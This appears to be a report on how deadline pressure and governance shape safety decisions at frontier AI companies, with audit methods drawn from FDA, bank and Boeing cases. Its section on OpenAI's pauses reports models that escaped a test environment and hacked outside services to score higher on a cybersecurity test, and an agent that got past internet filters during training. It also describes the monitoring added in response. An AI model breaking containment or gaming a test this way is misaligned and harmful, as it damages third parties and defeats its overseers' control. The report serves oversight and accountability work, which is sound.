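The odds ratios here are calculated from rounded percentages. The odds of a problem are the share of drugs with one divided by the share without, so the corrected ratio is (15/85) ÷ (5/95), or about 3.4. The correction reduced the odds ratio by more than a third but barely changed the difference in percentage points, because the ratio is very sensitive to the small number of problems in the comparison group. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems near deadlines and 11 at other times. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is roughly 1.5 to 8, so the link is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

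Throckmorton's remark is hard to reconcile with these data. Only 88 of the 314 drugs (28%) counted as near a deadline, so he and the researchers apparently used different dates or different definitions of "near".

Even if the link is real, hurry may not have caused the problems. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend the whole ten months on difficult ones. The difficult drugs would then cluster near the deadline and have more problems later, however carefully the FDA reviewed them. Carpenter accepted that everybody works under deadlines but argued that the FDA's deadlines were "kind of stand-ins for pressure" to approve.

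*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black box warnings. Co-author Clark Nardinelli was also the FDA economist who wrote to the journal about Carpenter's study. The result weakens the claim that the law made drugs less safe overall. But it does not contradict the deadline study, because the law could have concentrated risky approvals near the deadline without increasing their total number.

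A model that an AI company approves the day before a product launch may have had little testing, or a great deal because testers kept finding faults. An auditor should find out how many faults were still open in the final week, and whether testers resolved them or managers decided to accept them.

### Measures of deadline pressure

Five indicators reveal more than the number of releases, although a company could game each of them.

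| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | days and staff hours spent testing the final version | testers may repeat easy checks |
| Planned tests finished | tests finished before release ÷ tests in the original plan | managers can plan fewer tests |
| Safety delays | launches delayed or cancelled on safety grounds ÷ launches scheduled | a careful company may fix problems too early to need a delay |
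| Waivers | approved exceptions to release rules per release | a company with loose rules needs few exceptions |
| Reporting gap | days from the release to publication of its safety report | a prompt report may leave out unfinished tests |

Auditors should count testing time from the final version of a model, because engineers may keep training it while others test it. Suppose testers spend 30 days on a model and engineers retrain it on day 26. The company could truthfully report 30 days of testing, but the released version would have been tested for only four. Tests on the earlier version still provide some evidence, especially if the retraining was minor, so auditors should record both numbers.

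Auditors need the original test plan to interpret the share of planned tests a company finished. If a company plans 40 tests and finishes 36, it scores 90%. If it plans only 20 for the next model and finishes them all, its score rises to 100% even though the number of tests falls by almost half.

Safety delays and waivers are easiest to interpret together. A company with many waivers and no delays has found a way to release on time regardless of test results. The number of waivers alone is not very informative, since NASA's exceptions were properly approved and still allowed departures from safety standards to become normal.

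If a company publishes a model's safety report after releasing the model, a hospital or regulator cannot use the report to decide about the model before it is in use. A gap of three weeks could mean that the company finished its tests on time but was slow to edit the report, or that it released the model before finishing the tests. An auditor could tell which by checking the dates on the test results.

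Automation makes all of these measures harder to interpret. AI News reports that OpenAI is expanding its automated tests as model updates become more frequent, while experts continue to investigate some risks in depth. An automated test that takes an hour may replace a week of manual work, so a fall in testing days could reflect better tools. The auditor should therefore look separately at how much time experts get, because experts can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for.

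Rivals' releases can also create deadline pressure. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. This clause could bring a release forward even if nobody at OpenAI has set a date. An auditor could ask whether OpenAI has ever used the clause, and how soon after a rival's release.

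### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

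OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that immediately after the incident, the company halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

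A second reason for the slowdown was that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, as the company determined on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

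This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A company under deadline pressure could recover that capacity by monitoring less, so an auditor could track whether the monitoring continues after the publicity fades. OpenAI also says that, as work resumed, it gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into its new secure environments. An auditor could check this against the dates on which each project restarted.

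On 20 September, about a month after the announcement, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

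OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company now bars internet access during frontier training.

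During the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI follows this rule, an auditor could compare the date of each document with the date the run continued. That would extend the idea of a reporting gap to training, where the September breach occurred.

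### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic at first responded more confidently to the July incident. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too.

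On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons for the delay, which were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

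*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to projects that include alignment. The transfer is easier to verify than a postponed date, because payroll and project records show where people work. An auditor could check in the spring whether the employees had returned to their old teams.

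### Weak pressure or an earlier failure

A pause could mean that a company feels free to give up time for safety, or that it hurried until something went wrong. The table shows an invented example with 100 companies under weak deadline pressure and 100 under strong pressure, in which strong pressure is assumed to make serious incidents three times as common.

| | Weak pressure | Strong pressure |
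|---|---|---|
| Companies with a serious incident | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, companies that pause | 9 | 18 |
| Companies without an incident | 90 | 70 |
| Of these, companies that pause | 18 | 7 |

After an incident, 90% of companies under weak pressure pause, compared with 60% of those under strong pressure. Yet two-thirds of the companies that pause after an incident are under strong pressure, because more companies under strong pressure had an incident. Among companies that pause without an incident, 72% are under weak pressure.

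The first result depends on the assumption that pressure causes incidents. If only ten companies in each group had an incident, and the same proportions paused, nine of the 15 pauses would come from companies under weak pressure. So an auditor cannot use a pause after an incident to judge how much pressure a company is under unless the auditor already knows how strongly pressure affects safety.

OpenAI's pauses show that the company would accept what it called "great cost and delays" once its models had broken into other companies' systems, but not whether it would have slowed down for a warning from its own staff. The pauses also do not prove that deadlines caused the breaches, since a company in no hurry could also have overlooked a gap in a filter.

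Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of weak pressure, or of a company willing to resist it, because no incident forced the decision. The delay was also expensive, since Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether it uses it or not. But only Anthropic knew that it had planned to start in November. Late chips or unfinished research could have caused some of the delay, and an auditor would need the training plan from before the decision to rule that out. The autumn's incidents across the industry may still have influenced what security Anthropic considered adequate.

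The delay also did not affect the models Anthropic already sells, so the company lost no immediate sales. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. An auditor could ask for a list of those occasions, with the planned and actual release dates and an estimate of the sales lost. The most informative entries would be finished models that Anthropic held back because of a test result while customers were waiting for them.

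## Governance structure and the power to stop a release

Decision rights are the formal powers to approve, delay or stop a training run or release. Dario Amodei could postpone Anthropic's next training run because he is its chief executive. If he had wanted to start it and others at the company had wanted to wait, the outcome would have depended on who held these rights. An auditor can trace them by asking who appoints the board, who can remove the chief executive, who can block a release, who can overrule the block, and whether anyone has used these powers.

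The answer to one question about a company's governance means little without the answers to the others. Suppose a company gives its head of safety a veto over releases, but the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, and most of the directors are executives who report to the chief executive. The veto then lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. Giving an outside director the sole power to dismiss the head of safety would strengthen the veto, even if its terms stayed the same.

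The power to stop a release is hardest to judge when no one has used it, because the company may never have needed it or the people who hold it may have learned not to try using it.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic had to describe its structure in detail before it sold shares to the public. Its October 2026 registration statement lists five classes of share, three of which exist only for voting.

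| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders, employees and other investors | one per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | yes |
| F | a company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes most of the directors | none |
| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters only | none |
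| N | mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires a vote | yes |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects three of the seven directors. The founders win it whenever they agree. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

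Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in the controlling vote, so an auditor should not assume that founders who sell shares are losing power.

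Founder control is common, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. The trust is more unusual. It elects the other four directors, although one of those seats requires an additional approval (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that keep the trustees from having a financial interest in the company, so a trustee loses no money if delaying a release lowers the share price.

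The trust has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic went public. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, so they must rely on others to tell them whether a test was adequate. Trustees from the AI industry would understand the tests better but might have friends or future employers there.

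### When others can overrule the trust

The trust's designers gave shareholders a way to overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could assess this safeguard without knowing the thresholds. A few investors with enough shares might be able to reach the threshold together.

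Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which relies on automated source checks, puts the threshold at 85% of voting power from November 2025. The company's charter seems to have given shareholders less power. Before the listing, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Both accounts could be right if the 85% rule came from the trust agreement, a separate document that was not public at the time.

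The listing changed who could overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, the investors that worried earlier critics, held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock afterwards, but their Class N shares carried no general vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

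If Mowshowitz is right, the founders' 50.1% is not enough to defeat the trust, and employees could decide a lasting dispute between the two. Their choice is hard to predict because many joined Anthropic for its stated mission, but much of their wealth now depends on its share price.

An auditor should find out how many votes the founders and employees would need and what the vote could change. Removing one director is a smaller step than abolishing the trust. The auditor should also ask how long the process takes. If it takes two months, directors chosen by the trust could still hold up a launch planned for next week, even if they eventually lost.

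The trust's position will probably strengthen as the founders leave, because the Class F share will then lapse. At that point the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to stop a hostile buyer from replacing the whole board at once.

### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

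The trust has no direct say over releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the registration statement, trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. To stop a release, the trust would have to persuade the directors it had chosen, or replace them. It does receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

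It is also unclear whether a release has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for this. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy, then informed the board and the trust.

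The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its nominating committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq requires independent directors to handle nominations, except at companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's power over the board. The trustees must notify the nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. The committee cannot veto the choice, but Amodei, an executive whom the trust is supposed to help oversee, learns of it in advance.

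Vacancies can matter more than the formal rules. A director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, including the two Amodeis. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided an evenly split vote on a release that autumn, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board. An auditor should therefore check how many directors chosen by each side are serving.

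The US government has already used its power to stop Anthropic's models. In June 2026 Amazon told officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model that could expose its hacking abilities. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and a second model, Mythos, and imposed export controls that led the company to take both offline entirely (Axios, *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, yet its warning had more effect on a product than any known shareholder vote. An audit that examined only the company's charter would miss this kind of influence.

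### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In its registration statement, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

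Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Suppose testers find a 2% chance that a new model will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. A board could comply with the law whether it delayed the release or approved it. Courts generally accept such a decision if the directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgement could have approved it. Public benefit status therefore makes it easier for directors to defend a decision to give up profit for safety, but rarely forces them to make one. Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a release if they believe a disaster would cost shareholders more than the delay.

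Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets* gives the threshold as 2% of the stock or, for a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Many of its employees will own more than that, so they could in principle bring a case. A hospital harmed by a faulty model could sue for its losses under other laws, but it could not sue to enforce the company's public purpose.

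Companies can also give up public benefit corporation status. xAI started in Nevada in 2023 with that status and had dropped it by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later. An auditor should check who would have to approve such a change and whether the company would have to announce it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director, under an agreement with California's attorney general. On paper, this gives the foundation more power over the board than Anthropic's trust has.

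OpenAI also has a clearer rule for stopping a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, so the committee can act on dangers the thresholds don't cover.

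The foundation's independence is less certain, because many of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. An auditor could ask what part the committee played in OpenAI's two training pauses that year, and whether it has ever ordered a halt that Altman opposed.

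Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable outside body with a known power to halt a release. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a little over half of the votes in 2025. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. Internal councils review the division's models, but their members are employees, so objecting to a release may mean opposing their own managers.

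xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and held more than two-thirds of its votes before the merger. If a safety officer blocked a release, Musk could overrule the decision, and the directors who might restrain him depend on his votes for their seats.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | the trust chooses four, the founders in practice choose three | the foundation | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its founders | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk |
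| Who can remove the person in charge | the board | the board | Alphabet's management | SpaceX's board, in theory |
| Who can block a release | management, and the board through its authority over management | Altman or the foundation's safety committee | management | management |
| Outside body with a stated power to halt a release | none | the foundation's safety committee | none | none |

The table ranks companies' formal powers, not how careful they are. A cautious founder with complete control could stop a release in an afternoon, while a divided board might argue for weeks. But xAI's safety depends heavily on one person's judgement, and an auditor has little reason to expect that judgement to stay the same when money is tight.

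### Evidence from banks

The best statistical evidence that internal checks matter comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how powerful and independent risk managers were at large US bank holding companies. They took the information from annual reports and other public filings. The index included:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was a senior executive
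- whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than its counterparts at other banks

The index treats the risk officer's pay, relative to the chief executive's, as a sign of status. A bank that pays its risk officer a tenth as much as its chief executive probably gives that officer less influence than a bank that pays half as much. An auditor could calculate the same ratio for the head of safety at an AI company. The governance grades in the AI Safety Index, by contrast, depend on a panel's judgement.

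Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, performed better, and had shares that were less exposed to extreme losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the index before the losses, so hindsight could not have influenced it. They also included banks that came through the crisis well, which studies of disasters leave out.

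The main difficulty is that a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and refuse dangerous loans. If so, a reckless bank could copy the safer bank's organisation chart without becoming safer. Following banks over many years helps to separate the effect of structure from lasting differences in caution, but a bank could become more cautious and strengthen its risk department at the same time. Banks also have decades of data on how often borrowers default, while the head of safety at an AI company may have to stop a release based on a few worrying tests. The same formal rank might therefore give that person less influence in an argument.

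### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main part of the case to proceed. At that stage, the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true. The shareholders had based many of those claims on the board's own minutes and papers.

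On those facts, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors did not regularly set aside time to discuss it, though they often discussed production schedules. Management was not required to report safety problems to the board and did so only when it chose to. The directors held their first call about the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case before trial.

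Boeing's directors could have dismissed the chief executive or asked for the 737 MAX to be grounded, but they had no reliable way of learning that they should. An auditor must therefore check what information reaches the board as well as what powers it has. A single case doesn't show how often the lack of a safety committee leads to a crash, and even an attentive board might have accepted engineers' assurances that the aircraft was safe.

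An auditor could ask an AI company for its board papers from the past year and count the hours the directors spent on safety. The count would be more useful with the dates of those discussions, because a board that discusses safety only after an incident has left the earlier release decision to someone else.

### Whether bad news reaches the board

Employees often know about a danger before directors do. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, urged the programme's general manager to halt production because tired staff were making mistakes. Production continued, and Pierson later wrote to the chief executive. He reached the board only in February 2019, after the first crash. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to the aircraft's flight-control software rather than assembly mistakes, so an earlier warning from him might not have prevented them.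 But his case shows that a serious concern could take eight months to reach the board.

Whistleblower protection can shorten that delay by making it safer for employees to bypass their managers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Larger developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

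The law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report must be serious. An ordinary engineer who sees that testing has shrunk from twenty days to four might not qualify. Quarterly reports to directors are also slow for a company that releases models every few weeks. If someone raises a concern just after one report, directors could hear of it almost three months later, and by then the model may have millions of users.

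Auditors should not treat a large number of internal complaints as a bad sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used records from a large provider of complaint hotlines and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Staff at those companies may have trusted the system enough to use it. A company with no reports may have no problems, or its employees may fear being punished for speaking up. To tell which, an auditor could check what happened to the last few people who complained, including their pay and promotions, and whether any of their complaints changed a release.

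### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Critics of formal safeguards often point to OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the directors of its controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal right to do this was undisputed, and no shareholder could outvote them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

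Nobody legally overruled the board. The directors could have stood by their decision, but they might have been left running a company with hardly any staff. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal looked doubtful without Altman. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is therefore weaker in practice if staff can immediately move to a rival and stand to lose a lot of money if the dismissal holds.

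The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman was a poor test of the power to stop a dangerous release, because the directors were not trying to stop one. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, although Fortune (2026) says it was reportedly due in part to such concerns. Trust and safety are hard to separate here, since directors who think an executive is misleading them cannot rely on what he tells them about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

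The board also gave staff almost no explanation. Employees heard only that their chief executive had not been candid, and they might have reacted differently to evidence of a dangerous model. A six-week delay to a model would also threaten their jobs and shares much less than losing the chief executive did, so fewer of them might revolt. These replies are plausible, but nobody has tested them at a frontier company.

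OpenAI's later reforms only partly answer the objection. The safety committee's power to halt a release now appears in an agreement with California's attorney general, so if OpenAI ignored it, the company would risk a dispute with a public official as well as with its own directors. The 2023 board did not have that backing from a public official. Staff could still leave, however, if they thought the committee was wrong.

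Owners can also work around a guardian without removing it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension investments from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed", and called the arrangement ill-considered. Unilever left the members in place and in 2022 sold the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales over the board's objections.

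An AI company could do something similar by licensing a blocked model to a partner or moving its development to a subsidiary that the safety committee does not oversee. An auditor should therefore check whether a power to stop a release covers partners and subsidiaries. At Anthropic, the trust's right to advance notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model gives its directors a chance to object to such licensing.

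## How an auditor would examine a company's incentives

An auditor who wants to know whether a veto over releases works has to find out who has tried to use it and what happened to them. There is no standard procedure for this kind of inquiry. Brundage and colleagues propose a general sequence for auditing frontier AI companies, in which auditors agree on a scope, obtain access, gather and verify evidence, report, and continue monitoring. An incentive auditor could follow the same sequence, but would ask for different records and try to connect them to particular safety decisions.

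### Setting the scope

The audit should cover the whole company, including any subsidiaries and partners that can release its models. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a company by one part of it, such as its best-known product. For example, an auditor who looks only at the chatbot team might find that nobody there earns a launch bonus, and miss that another team earns commission for delivering custom models to large customers by a fixed date.

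The auditor should also write down what would count as a problem before seeing any records. Otherwise almost any pay plan can look dangerous, whether it gives executives few shares or many. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering questions, measures and criteria in advance, as many scientists do. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. An auditor can do both by reporting the later questions separately and treating their answers as less certain.

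### Obtaining the records

Each record is more useful when the auditor can compare it with another that the company keeps for a different purpose.

| Record | What to look for | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Pay plans | rewards for launches, growth or revenue | the bonuses, promotions and shares people received |
| Budgets | staff and computing power reserved for safety work | what the safety teams used |
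| Board minutes | when directors heard about a risk and what they asked | the papers they received beforehand |
| Launch records | planned tests, exceptions and approvals | dated test logs |
| Customer and funding contracts | deadlines, revenue targets and penalties | planned release dates |

Suppose a company reserves 10% of its computing power for safety research, but its logs show that safety teams used only 4%. Product teams may have taken the rest before a launch, or the safety teams may have had too few people to use it. The auditor would need to interview both groups to find out why, and would have had no reason to ask without the logs.

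Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict some of this material, especially pay records. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "clean rooms", as companies do during mergers, where a few outsiders can read confidential files under strict conditions. Replacing names with job titles also helps, except when only one person holds the title, such as the head of safety. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

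### Interviewing staff

The auditor should choose whom to interview, since a company could otherwise offer its most contented employees. For each release, the auditor should interview the person who ran the tests, the person who summarised the results and the person who approved the release. The auditor should also interview former employees whose exit agreements let them talk.

An auditor is likely to learn more by asking employees about specific events than about their values. Most people will agree that safety comes first, so the auditor should ask when they last requested an extra week of testing, who answered, and whether they got it. If nobody on a team can remember asking, the auditor should find out whether the schedule was generous or whether people had given up asking.

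Agreement among several witnesses is weaker evidence than it seems. US audit rules on fraud warn that employees may collude to give an auditor the same misleading explanation. Colleagues who have worked together for years may also honestly share a mistaken view, as NASA's engineers did about the shuttle's seals. The auditor should therefore check witnesses' accounts against messages and test logs from the time.

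### Tracing a release from warning to decision

The auditor can then reconstruct particular releases. The table shows an invented example.

| Day | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | test log | a tester gets the model to write working attack code |
| 2 | message to the team leader | the tester rates the risk as high and asks for two more weeks |
| 6 | summary for executives | the risk is now "moderate", and the request for more time has gone |
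| 9 | approval form | the head of products approves the release |
| 10 | customer contract | the company would owe a penalty for delivering after this date |
| 40 | payroll | the head of products receives a launch bonus |

The auditor should ask who lowered the rating between day 2 and day 6, and why. If engineers had added a filter on day 4 that blocked the attack, the lower rating was reasonable and the deadline may have had no influence. If nothing had changed except the approaching deadline, pressure is a plausible explanation, though the team leader may have thought the tester was too cautious.

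Comparing releases can help separate these explanations. Suppose the auditor traces eight releases with a late-delivery penalty and eight without, and finds that summaries toned down the testers' warnings in six of the first group and one of the second. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 4% of the time. The releases with penalties might still differ in other ways, such as being more complex, so the auditor should check for those differences too.

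The sample should include releases that the company delayed or cancelled, because a sample of launches alone would leave out cases where a warning delayed or stopped a release. It should also be random, and large enough for the auditor to find rare problems. If a company made 30 releases and suppressed a warning in three of them, a random sample of five would miss all three 57% of the time, and a sample of ten would miss them 28% of the time. The auditor can add a few suspicious cases, such as the releases tied to the largest bonuses, but cannot use those to estimate how common the problem is.

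### Grading, reporting and following up

An auditor should grade an incentive by how much of the chain from incentive to safety failure the evidence supports. A launch bonus by itself could receive the lowest grade of concern. The grade would rise if the auditor showed that somebody had changed a decision because of the bonus, and rise again if that decision had weakened a protection the company relied on. The size of the bonus is a poor basis for the grade because richer companies tend to pay larger bonuses.

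Two auditors should grade the findings separately before comparing notes. Suppose each grades 40 findings as minor or serious, and they agree on 32, or 80%. If each calls 70% of the findings minor, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.52, a company's overall result could depend heavily on which auditor examined it.

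Brundage and colleagues propose that the final report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and anything the company refused to show. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the record would include its objections. The board and relevant executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. In an incentive audit, those executives may include people whose bonuses the report criticises, so the auditor should give the report to the independent directors first.

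A finding can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the facts it depends on, and to lapse when those facts change. For an incentive audit, these would include the bonus plan, the company's main funding conditions and who can stop a release. An audit of Anthropic from early October 2026 would have needed revision in November, when the company listed its shares. If a company abolishes a launch bonus because of an audit, the auditor should also trace the next few releases, because staff may keep the habits they learned under the bonus.

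### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can establish depends on access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each including the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the organisation | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | ordinary use of several versions, with some safeguards switched off | organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | differences between documents and practice |
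| AAL-2, moderate | at least several months | partial view of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs | decision records, safety cases, past incidents, interviews across departments | problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | several years | everything, including training data | any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | very sophisticated deception |
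| AAL-4, very high | continuous | records that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware | several independently chosen teams, inspections at short notice | entirely new methods of evasion |

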